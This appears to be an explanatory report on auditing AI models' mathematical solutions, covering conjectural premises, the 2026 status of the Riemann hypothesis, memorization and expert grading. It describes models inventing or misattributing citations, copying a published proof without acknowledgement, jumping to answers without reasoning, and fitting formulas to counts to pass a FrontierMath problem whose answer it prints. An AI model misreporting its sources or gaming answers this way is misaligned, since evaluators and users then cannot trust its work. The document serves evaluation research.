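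Such intervals are rare. Atle Selberg showed in 1943 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the prediction is correct for almost all x. The heuristic is therefore safest in questions about averages. The simple model predicts that the largest gaps between primes up to x are about (log x)². Andrew Granville's version, which allows for Maier's effect, suggests that they reach at least 1.12 times that. A solver who gave the coefficient of (log x)² as 1 would be relying on the part of the model that Maier's theorem calls into question.

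### Artin's conjecture and a FrontierMath sample problem

An integer is a *primitive root* modulo a prime p if its powers leave every non-zero remainder on division by p. For example, 2 is a primitive root modulo 5, because its powers leave remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1, but not modulo 7, where they leave only 2, 4 and 1. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that every integer except −1 and the squares is a primitive root modulo infinitely many primes, and he also suggested what proportion of primes this would be (Johnston and Naik, 2026, *The least prime with a given primitive root and a variant*).

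A heuristic estimates the proportion of primes p for which 2 is a primitive root. The number 2 fails to be a primitive root modulo p exactly when some prime q divides p − 1 and 2 is a q-th power modulo p. About one in q − 1 primes p meets the first condition, and for those primes, one in q of the non-zero remainders modulo p is a q-th power. So each q causes a failure with probability 1/(q(q − 1)). If the failures for different q are independent, the probability that none occurs is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/20)···, or about 0.3740.

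When 5 replaces 2, the conditions are no longer independent. The number 5 is a square modulo every p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, so whenever q = 5 could cause a failure, q = 2 also causes one. Together, the two conditions leave 1/2 of the primes, rather than the 1/2 × 19/20 that independence would give, and the correct proportion is about 0.3936. Artin's first formula did not account for this, and calculations by Derrick and Emma Lehmer in the 1950s exposed the error.

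One of FrontierMath's public sample problems needs a similar correction. The *order* of a modulo p is the smallest positive k for which aᵏ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The problem asks, roughly, for the proportion of primes for which the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3. The answer is the first six decimals of that proportion, 367707.

A solver might begin by treating 2 and 3 as independent random elements. For each q, the highest powers of q that divide the two orders then agree with probability 1 − 2q/(q³ − 1), which is 3/7 for q = 2 and 10/13 for q = 3. Multiplying these probabilities over all q gives about 0.2733, the chance that the orders are equal. If 2 and 3 are interchangeable, each has the larger order in half of the remaining cases, or with probability about 0.3634.

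That is wrong in the third decimal, because 2 and 3 are not interchangeable. The number 2 is a square modulo p when p leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and 3 is a square when p leaves remainder 1 or 11 on division by 12. If p leaves remainder 5 on division by 8, 2 is never a square, but 3 is a square half the time. The rule for 3 also depends on whether 3 divides p − 1, which ties the condition for q = 2 to the one for q = 3. A solver who treats the two conditions together finds that the order of 2 is larger for 44.63% of the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3 and for 28.91% of those that leave remainder 2, which gives an average of 0.3677.

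A model can find out that it needs this correction without understanding why. Epoch AI allows each Python call 30 seconds, which is enough time to compare the orders for the primes below ten million. The random error in that count should be about 0.0006, small enough to rule out 0.3634. Getting six decimals from a count would take more than 200 billion primes. But a model could adjust its formula until it agreed with the smaller count, evaluate it precisely and submit the right answer, even though independence for all the other q would still be unproved.

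The problem's definitions make a proof possible. They fix a bound x and compare modified orders, in which primes q above x contribute the same factor to both sides. The answer is the limit of the proportion as x grows. With x fixed, Chebotarev's density theorem, which depends on no unproved conjecture, gives the proportion of primes that satisfy each combination of conditions. Some algebra shows that the dependences through squares are the only ones. Raising the bound changes the comparison only if the powers of some q above x differ, which has total probability at most the sum of 2q/(q³ − 1) over those q. This sum tends to zero as x grows, so the limit exists.

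For the actual orders, q can be as large as p − 1, and Chebotarev's theorem alone doesn't control the combined error from so many conditions. Christopher Hooley handled the same difficulty for Artin's conjecture in 1967 by assuming a form of the Riemann hypothesis. A solver who overlooks the modified orders and follows Hooley's approach would get the same six digits, but would rely on a premise that the problem doesn't require.

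### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive integers n, extended to complex numbers s. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of this function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes two generalizations. One covers Dirichlet L-functions, which replace the numerator 1 with certain repeating sequences. The other covers Dedekind zeta functions, one for each *number field*, a finite extension of the rational numbers.

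On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. In the announcement, he wrote that the method also settles the Dirichlet case and that he expected it to reach the Dedekind case "with more time". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof for the zeta function the next day. For the Dirichlet case, Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks of all five main theorems. Both that paper and Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't assume any unproved conjecture.

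A solver who cites the result still has to cite the Lean proof, which is unconditional, rather than the 265-page guide Rubinstein also wrote for human readers. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so on its own it is a conditional result.

The position on 1 December 2026 was:

| Functions | What mathematicians had proved | A result that depends on it |
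|---|---|---|
| Riemann zeta function | The full hypothesis | Selberg's theorem on short intervals |
| Dirichlet L-functions | The full hypothesis | Weinberger's list of 65 numbers |
| Dedekind zeta functions of totally real and CM fields | The full hypothesis, using three published theorems | – |
| Dedekind zeta functions of all number fields | No zeros with real part above 31/32 | Hooley's theorem needs the full hypothesis |

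The results in the top two rows are now unconditional, and so is a primality test that Gary Miller proposed in 1976. With a bound due to Eric Bach, the test determines whether n is prime by trying bases up to 2(log n)², which is fewer than 10,000 bases for a 30-digit number. A solver can use it in place of the Baillie–PSW step, although slower proven methods already existed.

Sometimes a weaker premise is enough. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a form of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł thinks most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this kind of result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Others follow only in a weaker form. One example is the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x. According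 to Cook's *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the October result bounds this error by a constant times x^(7/8) log x, and the full hypothesis would replace 7/8 with 1/2. At x = 10¹⁶, that would reduce the power of x from 10¹⁴ to 10⁸.

Hooley's theorem remains conditional, which is easy to miss because the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" can refer to different hypotheses. The encyclopedia article *Generalized Riemann hypothesis* lists Hooley's and Weinberger's results as consequences of the same hypothesis. Johnston and Naik state more precisely that Hooley's premise is the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. A model that combines "the generalized Riemann hypothesis is proved" with "Hooley assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis" would invalidly conclude that Hooley's theorem is unconditional.

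The proofs so far don't cover enough fields to close the gap. Hooley's argument for Artin's conjecture with the number 2 uses fields that contain both the complex q-th roots of 1 and the q-th root of 2. When q = 2, the Dedekind zeta function is a product of Dirichlet L-functions, so the November proof covers it. For q ≥ 3, the product includes other kinds of L-function. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 29 November 2026) extended Alpöge's method to fields generated by numbers whose defining polynomials have only real roots, and to a related class called CM fields, but Hooley's fields for q ≥ 3 belong to neither class.

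*A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Cureton and Thorner, 2026) proves that, for every number field, the Dedekind zeta function has no zeros with real part close to 1. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) gives the improved limit of 31/32 and cites a later paper that lowers it to about 0.875. Hooley's argument as it stands needs 1/2. However, someone may prove a conclusion without the original premise. Cureton and Thorner adapted their strategy from recent work on Artin's conjecture itself, so an evaluator should check the current status of both the conjecture and Hooley's assumption.

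### Checking a solution's premises

An evaluator should list the premises of a solution, look up the status of each, and ask whether the answer would change if one were false. In Lean, a single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. In ordinary written solutions, premises tend to be hidden in phrases such as "it is known that" and "we expect", in calls to library functions, and in the choice of where to stop a search.

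The list may contain more than one conjecture. For most x, more primes up to x leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that remainder 3 leads for 99.59% of x, measured on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis for the relevant Dirichlet L-function, and also that no integer relation holds between the heights of its zeros above the real line. The November proof settles only the first assumption, so a solution that answers 0.9959 and cites that proof still depends on the second. If the second is false, the percentage could be different.

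The status of a premise can also change over time. In September 2026, a model's solution that answered 65 to the question about ab + bc + ca and cited Weinberger's theorem without stating its condition had a serious gap. A reader can now fill that gap with one citation.

An answer can be correct even if a premise is false. If some Dedekind zeta function had a zero off the critical line, Hooley's proof would fail, but 2 could still be a primitive root for 37.4% of primes. PARI/GP, a widely used number theory program, also assumes a Riemann hypothesis by default when it calculates the *class number* of a number field, which measures how far unique factorization fails there. But if the hypothesis were false for that field, the program could return the wrong integer. PARI/GP has a separate command that certifies the result without that assumption, so the evaluator can check whether the model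 ran it.

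## Recognizing a problem as a known result

Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't proved, and a proved theorem is a safer premise than a conjecture. But a theorem that a model cites may not apply to the problem or may not exist, and the model may have memorized an answer without any argument for it.

For example, what remainder does 2³⁴⁰ leave on division by 341? The answer is 1. A relevant known result is Fermat's little theorem, which states that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. A model could reach the answer in any of these ways:

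- **Citing a theorem that applies.** Since 341 = 11 × 31, the solution treats the two primes separately. By Fermat's theorem, 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 11, and so does its 34th power, 2³⁴⁰. On division by 31, 2⁵ = 32 leaves remainder 1, and so does its 68th power, which is again 2³⁴⁰. So 2³⁴⁰ − 1 is divisible by both primes and therefore by 341.
- **Citing a theorem whose conditions fail.** The solution applies Fermat's theorem with p = 341, which isn't prime.
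- **Citing a source that doesn't support the claim.** The solution credits a textbook with a theorem that 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n whenever n is the product of two different primes ending in 1. No textbook can prove this, because it fails for 451 = 11 × 41.
- **Recalling the answer.** The number 341 is well known as the smallest composite n for which 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1, so the model simply writes 1.

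Only the solution that factorizes 341 is a valid derivation.

If a published theorem answers the question exactly, naming it and checking its conditions completes the derivation, although this shows skill at finding papers more than at solving problems. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how people and models grade university-level proofs, quotes a grader who gave Gemini 3.0 Pro half marks on a research-level problem. The model had found the right paper and summarized it plausibly, but the grader didn't consider this a proof because the model hadn't explained the paper's main idea.

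### Citations that fail

A theorem can seem to fit a problem but prove something slightly different from what is needed. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes an olympiad problem about sharing a circle of cupcakes so that everyone is satisfied. Grok 4 Heavy translated the problem into geometry and misapplied a theorem. Its argument proved only that a fair division exists if people can receive fractions of cupcakes, but the problem requires whole ones. In a problem about a network of roads between infinitely many cities, the same model made an inference that holds only for finitely many.

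Research problems give more room for such errors. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten problems whose proofs had never been public. At least two expert referees read each of the 39 solutions, and they found wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least a dozen. These errors often occurred at the hardest step:

- In a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. The rest of the proof was then trivial.
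- In a problem about random processes, the same model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. That difference contained the main difficulty, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting it.
- ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, gave two citations for a claim about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence. One source proves a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work.

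A false citation can also hide a conjecture. In a probability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a key lemma to sources that don't contain it. The referees noted that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was open. Checking only the premises labeled as conjectures would miss this lemma, because the model presented it as a known result.

How often this happens depends on the system. According to *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, a high percentage of citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 contained such errors when no separate program checked them. For Epoch AI, the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research, and in six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the stated result. In one case it credited a counterexample to two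 of his collaborators. He found GPT-5 Pro considerably more reliable on the same problems.

Newer systems cite even better, but First Proof reported in October 2026 that seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were mathematically correct and only four had adequate citations. A solution can prove every step without saying where the ideas came from, so poor citations don't always mean the derivation is invalid.

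### Known results in disguise

This happened with another of the June problems. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined at the ends after a half twist, must be at least √3 times as long as it is wide. He gave First Proof a related question about bands made of triangles. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof, in places line by line and with the same labels. None acknowledged following it, and two didn't cite his paper. The referees objected strongly but accepted the mathematics, because the solutions had carried the argument over to the new setting.

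All four systems recognized the connection to Schwartz's theorem, and three of them dealt with the difference between the theorem and the new problem. The fourth applied the theorem directly. The theorem doesn't apply because it concerns paper, which bends without stretching, while the maps in the new problem can distort the triangles.

Recognizing a connection also helps on FrontierMath. Deep Think solved five Tier 4 problems, including one by Jonathan Novak that no other developer's model had solved. It took the approach Novak had in mind. He told Epoch AI that the problem belongs to a fairly large class of limits from random matrix theory, all of which can be computed with essentially the same argument, so Deep Think didn't have to invent a method. His comment is about the approach and doesn't establish that the model justified every step.

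Dan Romik, another mathematician, wrote two test problems in the style of Tier 4. Deep Think got the correct answer to one by recognizing which known techniques were relevant and applying them heuristically, without fully justifying their use. Skipping the justification is risky. For example, a common way to find the limit of an integral as n grows is to take the limit of the integrand first and then integrate. For the integral of (1 + x/n)ⁿ from 0 to 1, this correctly gives the integral of eˣ, which is e − 1. For the integral of n²xe⁻ⁿˣ over the same range, it gives 0, but the true limit is 1. The technique requires a condition that only the first integral meets, so a solver who never checks it will get the second one wrong.

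Romik thought his other problem required more creative leaps, and Deep Think failed to solve it. However, o3-mini, an older and generally weaker model, had solved it, so the two problems are weak evidence about creativity in general.

Epoch AI has broader data from Tiers 1–3, where problem writers rated each problem from 1 to 5 on how much background knowledge, precise execution and creative problem solving it required. Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was only −0.09, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Epoch concludes that better knowledge of relevant mathematics and more precise use of it best explain the model's progress.

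The correlations support this only weakly. Even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success, and all three concern which problems the model solved, not how it solved them. The creativity ratings are also hard to interpret, because a problem requires less creativity from someone who knows a relevant result, and the problem's author may not know that one exists. One FrontierMath contributor believed a formula in his problem had never appeared in the literature, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

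Results that specialists don't know about are common. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes AI's work on problems in the theory of Banach spaces, which generalize ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions. It reports 126 full solutions, 140 cases in which the literature already contained the answer, and 116 in which the literature implied it. Some of the 126 solutions may also turn out to be known, perhaps in different terminology or as a consequence of a more general theorem. First Proof tries to remove such problems in advance. It dropped one candidate for the June set because a model immediately reduced the problem to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed.

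### Asking for the answer alone

When a solution gives no argument for its answer, a reader can't tell from the text whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out some other way. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, investigated this with a small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters). They had trained it with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In some of its solutions, the reasoning breaks down and the correct answer then appears without explanation, a jump they call a Miracle Step.

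Researchers tested whether a model could produce answers without reasoning by having it write only a final answer. They used beam search, which keeps many of the most likely continuations as the text grows, to list the model's top 64 candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had made an unexplained jump, compared with 63% of those where a correct answer followed some other flaw.

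Mang and colleagues suggest that memorization is a significant part of the explanation, and argue for this by ruling out alternatives:

- **The problems are easy.** The model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems in a single attempt, even when it can write out its reasoning.
- **The answers are easy to guess.** One benchmark comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Another, OlympiadBench, includes formulas and intervals.
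- **The model makes rough estimates.** The success rate should then be much lower on OlympiadBench than on AIME, but the rates are comparable.

Blind guessing can't explain the results, because 64 different guesses out of the 1,000 possible AIME answers would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. Informed guesses can be right much more often, and the candidates that Mang and colleagues print look like informed ones.

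In one AIME problem, a triangle has a circumscribed circle of radius 13 and an inscribed circle of radius 6, and the task is to find the product of two of its sides. The answer is 468, or 6 × 13 × 6. Of the 13 candidates printed for this problem, 12 are multiples of 13. There are 76 positive multiples of 13 below 1,000, so 64 different random guesses from among them would include the answer 84% of the time.

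Another problem asks for the number of starting numbers up to 2024 from which the second player can win a certain game. The answer is 809, because the second player wins for two out of every five numbers. Eight of the 13 printed candidates are within 1 of 2024 multiplied by 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 or 2/5. A model could produce this list by guessing that the winning numbers repeat in a short cycle, without having memorized anything.

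The rest of the argument also has weaknesses. A model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt may still include the answer among 64 candidates. A firmly memorized answer should usually be at or near the top of the list, so a better test would be how often the first candidate is correct. The gap between 83% and 63% is consistent with memorization, but it would also appear if the model jumped to answers that were easy to guess. Mang and colleagues describe the link as correlational.

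Memorization is still plausible here, since all four benchmarks use public problems. *ReFlect* (2026) tested for it by comparing how likely a Llama model was to answer the original question and a paraphrase correctly, and flagged four of ten AIME problems. In contrast, *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names and facts in reasoning tasks with invented ones, and found that direct recall isn't the main way memorization distorts recent models' reasoning. However, its tasks rely on factual knowledge, not advanced mathematics.

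Unpublished problems provide better evidence about the strongest models. In the October round of First Proof, at least one system solved each of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil solved nine. The solutions had never been public, so the systems couldn't have memorized them, but they may still have relied heavily on remembered methods. In the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. ProofCouncil's solution to the problem about random processes also used a known lemma, but in a novel proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless.

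### Checking a recalled result

To check a citation, an evaluator has to open the source and find the statement. Software can help with part of this. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a program that extracts each reference and searches for it on the preprint server arXiv. It counts the reference as found if an author's surname appears in the search results or more than half the words in the title match. This can expose an invented paper, but it would miss the false citation of Proposition 9.1, because Guth's paper exists.

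The evaluator then checks each of the theorem's conditions against the problem. For Fermat's theorem, this means confirming that p is prime and doesn't divide a. Qualifiers such as "finite", "smooth" and "almost" deserve attention, since many of the errors described above depend on one of them.

If a solution cites nothing, the evaluator can search for an earlier result it may have used, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI proof that resolves a problem posed by Paul Erdős. One forum user had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was thought to have solved first. This user found none for #728, but the paper states that one may still exist.

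Another check is to change the problem so that the known result no longer applies. Replacing 2³⁴⁰ with 3³⁴⁰ in the opening example changes the remainder from 1 to 56. A model that treats 341 as prime or repeats the old answer from memory will still output 1, while one that works with 11 and 31 separately can find the new answer in much the same way as before.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines small edits that change a problem's meaning with paraphrases that change only its wording. A model that relies on a memorized answer may still give it after the meaning changes, and may fail to give it after a paraphrase. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does.

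The altered problem should be about as hard as the original, or a wrong answer could reflect the extra difficulty. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), models scored 100% on a familiar task of designing automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. All of them failed when the task also included a new rule about order. The models may have memorized the familiar pattern, but the added rule may also make the task harder for anyone.

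## Auditing a model's reasoning step by step

Each check in the previous sections looks for one kind of shortcut, such as an untested fit or a theorem used where its conditions fail. But a reader usually doesn't know which shortcut to expect, or whether the model took one. In an *audit*, an expert reads a solution to decide whether the derivation is valid. The expert starts from the claims that the answer depends on, and so can catch an unjustified step of any kind.

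### The procedure

1. Work backwards from the answer and list every claim it depends on. A question about the smallest possible value needs at least two: that the value can occur, and that nothing smaller can. A question that asks for all solutions needs a claim that each one works and a claim that there are no others.
2. Mark each claim as proved, cited, computed or assumed. The mark depends on what the solution contains, whether or not the claim is true. A claim introduced by "clearly" or "it is well known that", with no argument or source, counts as assumed.
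3. Check the marks. Read the proofs, open the cited sources and compare their conditions with the problem, and rerun the computations to see that they cover every case.
4. Try to repair whatever failed by writing out the missing lines. If a few routine lines are enough, record a gap. If the repair needs an idea that the solution doesn't contain, record a missing idea.
5. Have a second expert repeat the work without seeing the first expert's notes, then compare the two lists claim by claim.

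Writing out the repair matters because the auditor usually knows the correct answer, which makes a hole in the argument look smaller than it is. A solution with a gap or a missing idea is not yet a valid derivation, but only the missing idea suggests that the model never solved the problem. A gap suggests that it wrote carelessly.

### A functional equation

Mang and colleagues print a solution that shows why the claims need separate marks. It comes from the small Qwen3 model they had trained to produce correct final answers. The task is to find all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that satisfy

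g^(f(n))(n) + f^(g(n)+1)(n) = f(n+1) + 1 − g(n+1)

for every n. Here f^(k)(n) means the result of applying f to n, k times in a row, so f^(2)(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and both pairs fail at n = 1. It then writes that it will take a different approach and substitutes the correct pair, without giving a reason for choosing it. Both sides equal 2 at n = 1, so the model concludes that the pair is a solution.

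To rule out other pairs, the model supposes that another solution exists, but it checks only g(n) = 1 and f(n) = n, the pair it already has. It also misreads f^(2)(n) as n² and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. Since this isn't true for all n, it concludes that its pair is the only solution.

| Claim the answer depends on | Support in the solution | Mark | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair satisfies the equation for every n | A check at n = 1 | Computed once, otherwise assumed | One line |
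| No other pair does | A faulty calculation about the same pair | Assumed | A new argument |

Adding a line that shows both sides equal n + 1 repairs the upper claim. The table leaves out the sudden guess because a solver may find a candidate in any way and justify it afterwards. The guess matters only for determining where the answer came from. The model may have remembered the answer, since the problem was on the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, or it may have tried the pair because it was the next easy one.

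Mang and colleagues classify the misread square as an error that doesn't affect the answer. That is true of what the model submitted, but only because it ignored what it had written. Taken at face value, n² + 1 = n + 1 fails at n = 2, which would mean that the model's own pair is not a solution. Calculated properly, the line becomes n + 1 = n + 1, the check that the upper claim was missing. It still doesn't help with the lower claim, which needs an argument like this one:

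1. Both g terms are at least 1, so the equation implies that f(n+1) is greater than f^(g(n)+1)(n).
2. For every k, f(m) is at least k whenever m is at least k. This is obvious for k = 1. If it holds for k and m is at least k + 1, then applying f repeatedly to m − 1 never gives a number below k, so by step 1, f(m) is greater than k. It follows that f(m) is at least m for every m.
3. Applying f therefore never lowers a number, and step 1 gives f(n+1) > f(f(n)) ≥ f(n). So f is strictly increasing, and f(n+1) > f(f(n)) then requires n + 1 > f(n). Together with step 2, this leaves only f(n) = n.
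4. The equation reduces to g^(n)(n) + g(n+1) = 2. Both terms are positive integers, so both are 1. This gives g(n+1) = 1 for every n, and the case n = 1 also gives g(1) = 1.

An experienced olympiad solver could find this, but nothing in the model's solution suggests it. The audit therefore records a gap in the upper claim and a missing idea in the lower one.

### A checklist of flaws

Four annotators read the same model's solutions to competition problems it had answered correctly, and Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws into six types. The examples below are theirs, except the one for the unexplained jump.

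| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Using an operation without checking its conditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, so it always is | 21 |
| Unexplained jump | The correct pair in the functional equation | 21 |
| Assuming a special case | Taking the largest triangle to be equilateral | 18 |
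| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The counts come from a model with 4 billion parameters, so the mix of errors may differ in larger models. An auditor can still use the list in step 3 to know what to look for in a line that seems fine. An unchecked condition is often only a gap in the derivation, and filling it may take one line, such as ruling out x = 0. Crossing out the sixes is an invalid method that can't be repaired, although the fraction can be reduced correctly in another way.

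The annotators discarded four problems because the mathematics was beyond them or they weren't sure they understood the solution. These were competition problems, and research problems need auditors with much more specialized knowledge.

### How far expert graders agree

IMProofBench, the set of research-level problems that includes the stable-graph question, has each problem's author grade the solutions. The author sees the problem, a sample solution and the model's answer side by side. Shuffled labels hide the models' names until the author has graded every answer to that problem. The author gives an overall score from 0 to 3 and also marks eight items "yes", "no" or "not sure". Four are for mistakes: incorrect logic, invented references or results, miscalculation, and misunderstanding of a concept. The other four are for understanding the problem, reaching the correct result, showing insight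 and being useful.

To test the method, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade answers to 43 questions and compared the grades in 144 pairs. They describe agreement on the overall score as high, at about 90%, counting two scores as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point. The graders gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of the comparisons. Two people picking scores at random would match exactly 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time.

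One point can also separate a 2 (major progress) from a 3 (a complete solution), so the 90% doesn't show that graders agree on whether a derivation is valid. The yes-or-no marks are more informative on that. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Some of this disagreement arose because the second grader did not know that a theorem the model cited exists and applies, and so marked a sound step as wrong. Schmitt and colleagues expect the problem authors to make this mistake much less often, since they know their own problems best, so the authors' grades are probably more reliable than the comparison suggests. Because a second reader from outside the field may reject valid work, two auditors who disagree should recheck the particular claim instead of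 averaging their scores.

### What auditors find in research-level solutions

A flawed IMProofBench solution often goes wrong in just one confident, unsupported claim, so an auditor learns little from counting correct lines. It is better to find the point where the problem suddenly becomes much easier and ask what justified that step.

Asking another model is a weak check because models can share a shortcut, as they did with the Turbo the snail problem. Epoch AI gave Grok 4 that problem ten times, and it answered 3 in several runs. Like Deep Think, it proposed using the first two attempts on two adjacent columns, but it also described the third attempt, a zigzag between the two monsters. The two models come from different companies, but both gave the correct answer and the same opening, which can't guarantee success on the third attempt.

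An audit can go further when the auditors see a model's *reasoning trace*, the text it produces before its final answer. For *Beyond benchmark scores* (2025), Epoch AI had 14 mathematicians read 29 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini-high on FrontierMath problems. They found that the traces showed extensive knowledge of mathematics but informal reasoning, which often built on conjectures with no attempt to prove them. The sample is small and covers one model from early 2025. OpenAI supplied the traces, and outsiders can't repeat the readings because the problems are private.

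#### Eleven attempts at one problem

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki studied eleven independent attempts by an unnamed frontier model to solve a Tier 4 problem he had written. The answer is a large integer, a sum over a family of algebraic objects. His paper, *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, divides the official solution into seven steps and records which steps each attempt found, fully or in part.

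All eleven attempts began the same way and at least partly found the structure and the numerical invariant that the first two steps require. Only one fully found the last step, a symmetry that makes most of the calculation cancel, and it was also the only one with the correct answer. Of the other ten, five submitted programs that gave wrong answers, three guessed a number by extrapolating from small cases, and two answered zero.

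The three guesses were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high, so they were within about 0.4% of one another. Naskręcki thinks they were probably this close because all three relied on the same faulty estimate. Someone without the answer key could easily have taken their agreement as a sign that they were approaching the correct answer.

The successful attempt also shows a limit of scoring by steps, since a model can discover a step without proving it. The model submitted a program instead of deriving the number analytically, could not run the program for the size the problem asked about, and called its answer "our best guess". Finding all seven steps is strong evidence that it had the intended solution and not a lucky shortcut, but the analysis scores only discovery. An audit would also need to mark whether each step the program relied on was proved.

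Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and some of the scores don't follow the stated rule of 1 point for each step fully discovered and 0.5 for each step partly discovered. Applying that rule to the step-by-step table raises the score of every unsuccessful attempt by 0.5 to 1 point, and their average from 2.2 to 2.9 out of 7. A second reader would have caught the discrepancy, though the main findings don't depend on it.

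#### Newer models

In early 2025, the best model in *Proof or Bluff?* averaged less than 25% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and common failures in the models' proofs included flawed logic and unjustified assumptions. A year later, models could do much harder problems, but IMProofBench's graders still marked incorrect logic more often than any other mistake. They found it in 40% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they graded, completed only about half of the problems. Around 10% of all solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of some concept.

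The referees in First Proof's June 2026 round audited models of about the same generation. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. "Basically right" is a looser standard than a valid derivation, since it allows gaps that an expert can fill.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Developers often withhold the full reasoning trace and show users only a summary or a final write-up. An auditor can still check whether the write-up proves the answer. It does if every claim in it has support, even if the model guessed the answer first and found the argument afterwards.

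A write-up is much weaker evidence of how the model found its answer. In some of its olympiad solutions, Deep Think referred to "the thought process" or "the thought block", which Epoch AI took to mean its hidden trace. The model had apparently accepted an argument while working on the problem, then found a gap in it when writing the solution. The write-ups revealed this in those cases, but more polished ones could have hidden it.

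A model can also have a good argument but leave it out of its answer. Naskręcki and Greta Panova, two mathematicians who tried Grok 4 for Epoch AI, found its answers very short. Naskręcki added that its reasoning was often "full of gaps" even when he pressed it for a justification. When an answer is this short, the auditor should record its claims as unsupported and ask for more detail before concluding that the model guessed.

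Even a model's trace may not show how it reached its answer. Mang and colleagues cite several studies in which models that were biased towards an answer made up plausible reasons for it. Schmitt and colleagues found no sign that models knowingly presented flawed arguments, but the researchers often had no trace to examine.

### Using a model as the auditor

Expert time is the main resource an audit uses, so researchers often have another model read the solutions. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for false positives and compared its decisions with experts' decisions. The model reached an F1 score of 0.90, which combines the share of flawed solutions it catches with the share of the solutions it flags that are in fact flawed.

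A judge's approval is less reliable when more of a model's solutions are flawed, so it is least reliable for the models that most need auditing. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of flawed solutions, and 90% of the solutions it rejects are flawed. If 30 of 100 solutions with correct answers are flawed, the judge rejects 27 of them along with 3 sound ones, and 3 of the 70 solutions it accepts are flawed. If 80 of the 100 are flawed and both percentages stay the same, it accepts only 20 solutions, and 8 of those are flawed.

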